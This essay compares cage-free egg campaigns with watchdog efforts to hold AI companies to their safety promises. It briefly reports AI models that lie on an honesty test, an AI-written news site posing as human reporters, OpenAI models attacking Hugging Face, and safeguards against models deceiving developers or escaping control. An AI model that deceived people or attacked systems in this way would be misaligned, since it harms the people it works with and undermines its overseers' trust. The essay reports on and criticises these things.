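Ben Stevenson, an animal-welfare researcher who had also taken part in AI protests, warned in a comment on Harris's essay that companies might make "alignment-washed" promises, which sound like safety measures but change little, or satisfy the wording of a demand while defeating its purpose. But he advised campaigners not to dismiss promises about AI's present-day harms as mere show, because they would need allies who cared about those harms.

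OpenAI's evaluator programme shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept a promise. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups could read Slack, which employees use to message each other.

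If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

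Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's commitment. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has plausibly kept that pledge, because it is much vaguer than Altman's commitment.

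The programme still has substance, because Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Few egg campaigners got that much access to a company's records.

In 2023 Stevenson thought that more radical tactics would not help while AI companies and governments said they intended to regulate. Harris replied that tougher groups might be needed to make companies act on their intentions. The two-month gap between Altman's vow and OpenAI's programme supports Harris's view. "Employee-like access" could mean reading Slack and talking to anyone in the building, or talking only to colleagues on an approved list. Campaigners who wanted the broader version would have had to spell it out in their demand and press for it before OpenAI settled the terms.

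## The Midas Project: a cage-free campaigner's watchdog for AI companies

Tyler Johnston tried the idea himself in early 2024, about half a year after his exchange with Harris, by founding The Midas Project, a non-profit that presses AI companies to act more safely. It is the clearest case of direct borrowing from the egg campaigns, because Johnston had worked on them. Its first campaign targeted a single company, as The Humane League might have done, and achieved little. Since then it has mostly monitored companies' safety policies and investigated the industry's political work.

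### From The Humane League to AI

Johnston joined The Humane League straight from college, where he studied English literature. He wrote material meant to persuade executives before a public campaign began. He told Amber that at the time he expected to stay in animal advocacy and doubted that AI risk was ready for public outreach. He thought AI safety could perhaps manage with a few good communicators, while the animal movement needed all it could get.

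He discusses applying the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs to AI companies in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a November 2025 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute. He also discusses how public pressure can work on companies much larger than the group applying it.

The method described on the group's website also looks like that of cage-free campaigns. The Midas Project works out what good practice is, urges companies to adopt it, checks whether they follow their own policies, and presses them in public if they don't. It also promises scorecards. The group is named after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Some AI researchers use the story to warn about powerful systems with badly chosen goals.

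The Midas Project had far less money than the animal groups. In a late 2024 funding appeal, Johnston wrote that it had got started that summer on less than $25,000, with him as the only full-time employee. He wanted another $119,000, but some institutional funders found it hard to support such an adversarial group because of the reputational and legal risks, so he depended on small donors instead.

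### The campaign against Cognition

The group's first target was Cognition, the maker of Devin, an AI agent that writes software. A customer describes a task, and Devin carries it out with its own browser, code editor and command line. The Midas Project asked Cognition to test Devin for dangerous abilities.

This demand was fairly easy to meet. Cognition resembled a restaurant chain more than OpenAI does, because it bought its main ingredient: Devin ran on other companies' models, including OpenAI's o1. Cognition could have made the excuse that testing the models was its suppliers' job. But Devin gives the models the means to browse the web and run code, so testing the models alone might miss what the finished product can do.

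The campaign put little pressure on Cognition. The group had some volunteers and an online platform for digital activism with about 60 users, whereas more than 100,000 people had signed the petition against Yum! Brands. Cognition sells to programmers and businesses, so most people weren't customers who could boycott it. By Johnston's rule that a company gives in when resisting would hurt it more than complying, even a demand that was easy to meet was likely to fail.

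Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* first appeared on 4 September 2024, soon after the group started work. Johnston counts its release as a response to the campaign, but it did not do what the campaign asked. The current version bars customers from using Devin to write malicious code or attack other people's systems, but does not commit Cognition to testing how well Devin could do either. The company has revised the policy twice, once to mention other companies' use policies and once to cover more of its own products, and neither revision added a promise to test. *Devin*, an entry in the MIT AI Agent Index, lists no safety evaluations by Cognition and no outside testing.

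The only evidence connecting the policy to the campaign is the timing and Johnston's own account. The policy is part of Cognition's terms of service, and a company selling software to businesses would probably have needed such a policy anyway, though the campaigners may have led Cognition to adopt it sooner.

Johnston admitted to potential donors that the group had no strong record of getting companies to change how they assess risk, and that its first campaign was probably the best argument against funding it. He thought such campaigns needed a critical mass before companies would take the threat to their reputations seriously. The group therefore needed money to win, but a victory would have been its best way to raise money. He wrote that he would consider closing the group or moving to a related strategy if he saw no clear signs of impact.

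### Watching companies' own rules

The Midas Project had already built Watchtower, a tool that one person could run. It logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases in which the group believes a company has broken its policy. Watchtower most resembles Chicken Watch, but campaigners had asked for the pledges in Chicken Watch, while AI companies mostly wrote their own rules. A company can hardly call its own rule unreasonable, but it chose the wording and can change it.

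A rule with a number in it is the easiest to enforce, because readers can see what limit a company set even if they disagree about where it should apply. In August 2025 xAI published a policy that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for The Midas Project's own publication, Model Republic. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own.

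Google's rule was more open to interpretation. The company promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

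A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproved. By asking twice, the group got Google to disclose that it had done tests it had not mentioned before. Egg campaigners email supply managers privately for a similar purpose, but they also want a promise.

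In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said that the prospect of a ruinous pause put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not believe that it had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Egg pledges do not have this problem, because it is hard to misjudge whether a hen is in a cage.

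Gallagher also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy California's new AI safety law. The detailed policy remains voluntary, and the legally binding document commits the company to little. An outside auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed the thin document without learning much about safety, so Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as one already does for accountants. Gallagher quotes an opposing view from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

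Watchtower lacks a network like the one behind Chicken Watch, in which groups in dozens of countries can ask local suppliers what a company buys. The Midas Project relies mainly on companies' published documents and their answers to its questions, so it would probably miss a breach that left no public trace.

The log may also deter companies from quietly editing their policies, because they expect someone to notice. The number of entries isn't a good measure of this effect, because it also depends on how hard the group looks for changes. A researcher could get better evidence from archived copies of companies' websites, by comparing how often companies on the log and similar companies outside it weaken their policies without announcing it.

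### Accusations under California's law

Since January 2026 the group has been able to claim that some broken promises are also illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leaves the content largely to the developers. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston calling this a low floor.

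He made that remark in February, when The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model with that rating. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

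OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of working independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Two outside critics of OpenAI, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

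A second, simpler accusation came in September. OpenAI had published another framework in May, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The company said that its older framework was still the foundation of its safety work and that it was confident it had complied. But The Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control.

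The September case resembles a cage-free pledge much more than the February case does. Anyone can check whether a document contains four ratings without measuring a model's independence, and OpenAI could presumably end the dispute by publishing the ratings. Humane World for Animals used a similar tool when it complained to the securities regulator about McDonald's promise on pigs.

The threat is weak so far. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher values OpenAI at $730 billion, so three maximum fines would total about four millionths of its value. An official finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fines, but in February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

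### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project has targeted OpenAI from the beginning. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and its non-profit board later came to control a business that capped investors' profits. In 2024 the group helped lead a petition against what it saw as OpenAI's slow abandonment of its non-profit mission. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure, the group and another watchdog published the OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's conduct.

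*The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a press release from the Midas Project's partner, the Tech Oversight Project, counts more than 200 sources. It lists restrictive secrecy agreements for departing employees, threats to shares they had already earned, safety commitments OpenAI had not kept, and board members with possible conflicts of interest. The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep its limit on profits, put its mission first and accept strong oversight.

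The nearest equivalent to the OpenAI Files in animal campaigns is the undercover investigation, but a film from an egg farm shows viewers something new that they understand at once. The Files were mainly a compilation, and Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that the press had already reported much of the material. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The demands were also harder to explain than "no eggs from caged hens", because readers had to know how OpenAI's non-profit and its business were connected. The report was probably more useful to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to approve the restructuring, than to people who might cancel a ChatGPT subscription.

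The report cannot have caused OpenAI's main retreat on the issue, which came a month before it was published. In May, the company dropped its plan to make the business fully independent and proposed to leave the non-profit in control.

The group also organised an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about the restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, as did civil-society organisations. These signatories are the closest The Midas Project has come to having the support of a coalition like the Open Wing Alliance, though signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than joining the alliance.

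### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing the company to stop its restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its other critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the company sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits. Johnston and his group were told to hand over details of every source of funding, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's structure, which would have exposed confidential conversations with former employees. Johnston found a lawyer and by October had avoided handing over everything, but every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down. He knew from farm-animal campaigns that companies threaten their critics with defamation suits. In most countries, careful fact-checking offers some protection against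 those suits, but it does not help against a subpoena, which can burden a critic with paperwork even when nobody alleges that the critic wrote anything false.

OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons in posts that Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces and attacks in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon said that after Musk sued, several organisations had campaigned on his side, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", which raised questions about who funded them and whether they were working together. He also defended the subpoenas' broad wording as standard, because lawyers on each side then negotiate what to hand over. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the critics kept dodging questions about who was really funding them.

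Little supports the suspicion that Musk was funding the group. The question is still fair, since the group demands openness from others and Musk, as the founder of xAI, was a competitor as well as an opponent in court. But Johnston said the group had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year, so Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he were paying for it. Its largest institutional grant by late 2024 was $31,000 from the fund SFF. Johnston had been exploring the idea for the group in public since August 2023, so its appearance was not all that sudden. The group has also accused xAI of ignoring its own safety rules, which Musk would have little reason to finance.

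The Midas Project states on its donation page that it does not accept direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors, or gifts from those companies' leaders. The rule does not exclude donations from investors and ordinary employees, and donors can't be identified from a figure for total income. The Midas Project would answer OpenAI better by publishing a full list of donors, though this might expose them to subpoenas too.

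OpenAI asked for much more than a list. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told Field that it was hard to see how the requests were relevant to the Musk case, and the court said it was reconsidering how much OpenAI could demand after seeing their scope. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Johnston had warned donors that his work might turn employees at AI companies against safety concerns, but OpenAI's response gave some of them a reason to side with the critics.

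The publicity also had a drawback for the campaigners. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another subpoena recipient, complained that people were now talking about the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

### Investigating the industry's politics

In 2026 the group turned to how AI companies and their allies try to influence politics. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

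In April, Johnston found that software had written almost all of the 94 articles on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had forwarded him an email of loaded interview questions from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for the site. Johnston ran the email through a tool that detects AI-written text, Tom's Hardware reports, and then examined the site's code. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) summarises the connections he found, the most direct of which was to a public-relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. One of Novus's clients was a consulting firm with ties to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and had the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

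This resembles an undercover farm investigation more than the OpenAI Files do, because the evidence was new and anyone could see what was wrong with inventing a reporter. But the site is connected to OpenAI through a long chain of links, which Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". The site also had almost no readers, so exposing it prevented little harm directly.

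It quickly led the site to stop publishing new articles and prompted both OpenAI and Leading the Future to distance themselves from the site. In May, The Tech Oversight Project used the group's research to attack Leading the Future, after WIRED reported that the fund's non-profit arm was behind influencer advertisements that did not disclose who paid for them.

Brockman and his wife had promised the fund $50 million, but by October he had decided not to fulfil the promise, according to a New York Times report described in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Yildirim attributes the decision to an intense backlash. The fund had many other opponents, because it had spent tens of millions of dollars and campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI. The Midas Project probably added to the backlash, but nothing shows that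 it was decisive.

Brockman's decision would be a valuable concession to people who want stronger AI laws, but it does not change how OpenAI tests or releases its models. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI company adopted a safety measure because The Midas Project demanded it. The closest case is Cognition's use policy, which was not the measure the group had asked for. The egg pledges that companies announced jointly with animal groups left a public record of who had been involved. An AI company that quietly corrects a policy after a critical article leaves no such record, so The Midas Project may have had more influence than it can prove.

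## The Seoul commitments: AI safety promises with a deadline

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. These Seoul commitments are the closest AI equivalent of a cage-free pledge with a deadline, except that governments obtained them. Britain and South Korea announced them at the AI summit they hosted in Seoul. Egg campaigners can remind a company of what it agreed with them, but AI watchdogs had to enforce wording they had not negotiated.

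### What the companies promised

The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

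Each company had to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. The first four require a company to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other four paragraphs mostly concern investment, staff and openness. Paragraph VIII, which later caused trouble for Google, requires a company to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models.

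A cage-free pledge states the desired result, while the Seoul text leaves much of that to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds and consults its government "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text's eight paragraphs. Companies may withhold some commercially sensitive information. The promises apply only to "frontier" models, which are those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

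The Seoul commitments include a clause, before the numbered paragraphs, that allows the approaches detailed in all eight of them to "evolve in the future", as long as companies announce the changes and give their reasons. This is the most useful clause for a company reconsidering its commitments, which could argue that it may rewrite even the promise not to develop a dangerous model. Walmart's egg pledge also had conditions, but they concerned supply, price and customer demand, while the Seoul clause allows changes for any reason a company is willing to publish.

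### Grades at the deadline

The Midas Project had a scorecard, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, ready when the summit opened. The tracker recorded whether each company had met every component of the promise. It also graded each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out.

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Ten of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly met every component. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus.

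If the other six companies did meet every component, the fulfilment rate was 38 per cent. That is slightly higher than the rate for egg pledges due in 2025, about 30 per cent of which companies had kept by February 2026. But a company can write a policy on its own, while going cage-free depends on farmers rebuilding their barns.

Even companies that complied got low grades, because a policy can contain every required part and still be vague. The group found that every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. But it credited Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with covering serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

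Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. He had hoped that companies would compete to have the best policy, which would also have given legislators something to copy. Instead, he found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. Meta's policy, published shortly before the summit, promised to protect its models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable", which Johnston took to mean that Meta would do so if it suited the company.

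His warning applies more to the letter grades than to the number of companies that published nothing, which anyone can check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with a published framework in December 2025. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the 16 companies that originally signed in Seoul. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

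METR's first edition, in August 2024, had covered three policies. The Seoul deadline probably helped raise that number to 12, although by the end of 2025 a California law and a European code of practice also called for such policies.

METR also found that nine of the 12 policies have conditions for halting a model's release and eight have conditions for halting its development. The Seoul text requires both, and only six of the 16 original signers had both: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta failed The Midas Project's test, so the six companies that passed it are a different group.

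METR is generous in counting OpenAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release. The passages METR quotes let OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, accept any remaining risk and release the model anyway.

### What happened to the White House promises

Researchers have looked more closely at an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. In the peer-reviewed study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

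The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still protect the files, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company has good reason to keep its defences secret. Some of the companies also build few models of their own, and Apple had only five months to act, compared with 17 for the first signers.

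Wang and her colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. The Seoul commitments partly did this by requiring a document by a certain date. The introduction to the commitments also repeats all eight White House commitments, slightly reworded and still without dates.

| Scorecard | What earned credit | Result |
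|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Meeting every component of the Seoul promise | 6 of 16 companies |
| METR, December 2025 | Publishing a framework | 10 of the same 16 companies |
| Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Public evidence on 30 points in the White House promises | 54% on average |

All three scorecards depend mainly on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot.

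### The companies that were late

xAI met the February deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project named it among the companies that had fallen short, and a fuller version followed in August, six months late.

The August framework drew more criticism than the delay had. In it, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the site AI Lab Watch, argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. xAI's main safeguard against models escaping human control was a limit on how often a model could lie on the MASK test. The essay argued that this test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic behaviour, and reported that xAI had not replied.

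xAI broke that limit within a week. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 per cent of the time, just under the limit of 50 per cent. The limit would have allowed very dishonest models even if xAI had always respected it.

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the document with one written to comply with California's AI safety law, which took effect in January. The company had been six months late with a promise to two governments but was on time for a law that carried fines. The fines may not be the only reason, since by then the company also had more practice writing frameworks.

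The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published frameworks by June 2026. Mistral responded to the institute's criticism by arguing that publishing its models' weights lets the businesses using them build in whatever safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But Mistral had promised to publish its own thresholds, and someone who wants to misuse a model can also download the weights and leave the controls out.

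### PauseAI's campaign against Google

Google had a framework, but critics accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the protest group PauseAI, sets out the group's case date by date.

On 25 March 2025 Google let the public use the model free of charge, without publishing anything about safety tests. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". On 16 April Google published a six-page safety report, known as a model card, which did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later Google added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

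PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII. The second charge is stronger. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model before releasing it but sets no date for publishing the results, and Google said that it had tested this model. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how governments take part in their assessments. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models, had been involved, and Google did not answer.

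The group then escalated much as egg campaigners do. On 30 June it held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, expecting more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls it the group's biggest protest yet. PauseAI's British members also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported the letter's demands that Google count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases, and name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with the dates of the tests. These demands are much closer to a cage-free pledge than the Seoul text is, and the first would have stopped Google from postponing a safety report by calling a release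 experimental.

Google told Nolan that it was keeping its public commitments, and that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. The company had taken five months to name the institute, and its statement still didn't say when the testing took place. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, TIME magazine established that Google had not given the institute access before the release.

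A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. This is the best sign so far that a campaign changed how an AI company kept a Seoul promise. But the account comes from the campaigners and relies on the timing, and Google may have been planning to give the institute access anyway. Google had also published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June, around the time of the protest, but it had promised that report in May.

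Google released its Deep Think update in February 2026 without publishing new evaluations, which suggests that it has not accepted the demand for a timetable.

Google DeepMind was a good target for PauseAI because it has its headquarters in London and the British government had helped to obtain the promise, which gave British lawmakers an obvious reason to complain. Other companies got less attention for similar conduct. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That claim was defensible under the Seoul definition, since some of OpenAI's other models beat GPT-4.1 on many tests.

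### Promises to pause

A safety framework does little good if the company can release a dangerous model anyway. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but the companies' own documents support much of the finding.

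**Anthropic.** The company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the 2025 version, which METR quotes, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the stricter standard.

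The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

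Neither situation includes a careless competitor close behind Anthropic, which is when keeping a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped in that situation, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it had to keep it, as Kroger did when it replaced its 2025 egg pledge three years early. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom that companies without such a promise also have.

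The case for the new policy is that it relieves the pressure Karnofsky described and adds duties that outsiders can check more easily. Anthropic must publish risk reports and, about once a year, commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. But that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it every year without having to delay a model.

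Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released something similar.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still commits the company not to deploy a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows for an exception if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level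 more protective". Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the adjustment, but they would have to trust its judgement on most of the rest.

Google's February 2025 framework also made its protections depend on competitors. Google wrote that its adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", reasoning that some protections do much less good if only one developer uses them. Under a later version, which METR quotes, Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

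Meta wrote more bluntly in its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. By July 2026 one of the institute's reviewers had found that Meta, too, had backslid on pausing. The reviewers also criticised Meta for narrowing the risks its framework covers, not disclosing its thresholds and giving its board no power over releases.

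The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model has no exception for cases where competitors are less careful. Johnston made this point at the deadline by asking whether he had missed a clause that let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse. Companies can point to the clause that lets their approaches evolve. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their changes and gave reasons, so they may have complied with the wording of the Seoul text while dropping its most demanding part. Two months after the summit, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, had predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

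### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI did pause some of its work a month after the institute's report. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and on 7 August it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and stopped much other work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure computers.

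If a model reaches the critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its new security rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules were good enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

OpenAI reported that the pause came at great cost and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring required about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

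Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI (2023) had called the framework a "living document" from the start, and some revision makes sense when a company learns something new about its models. But a living document can also change just when its rules start to bind, as many egg pledges did when their deadlines approached.

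### The promises of November 2026

Campaigners can most easily enforce a promise that specifies an action, a deadline and a measure outsiders can check. A promise to buy no eggs from caged hens by 2025 has all three, but most of the newest AI promises do not.

France announced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. The text, which the Dutch government also published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of advanced AI as a collective responsibility that no state or company can manage alone. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

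The companies promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. These promises are specific, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the call as weak. Campaigners would need to know which systems a company must be able to shut down, how fast, and who will test the mechanism before they could hold it to that promise. Mistral also signed, though it had not published a framework by June, so its earlier promise may still have been overdue.

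On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. It would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved, but it set no date for this.

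The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but the limits would apply only once OpenAI's competitors had agreed to them.

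| Promise | Named act | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cage-free pledge | Stop buying eggs from caged hens | Usually 2020 or 2025 | Share of eggs that are cage-free |
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Whether the document exists and has the required parts |
| Paris Call | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing, incident warnings | None | No common risk limits |
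| Anthropic's training delay | Wait before pretraining the next model | January 2027 | When the run starts |
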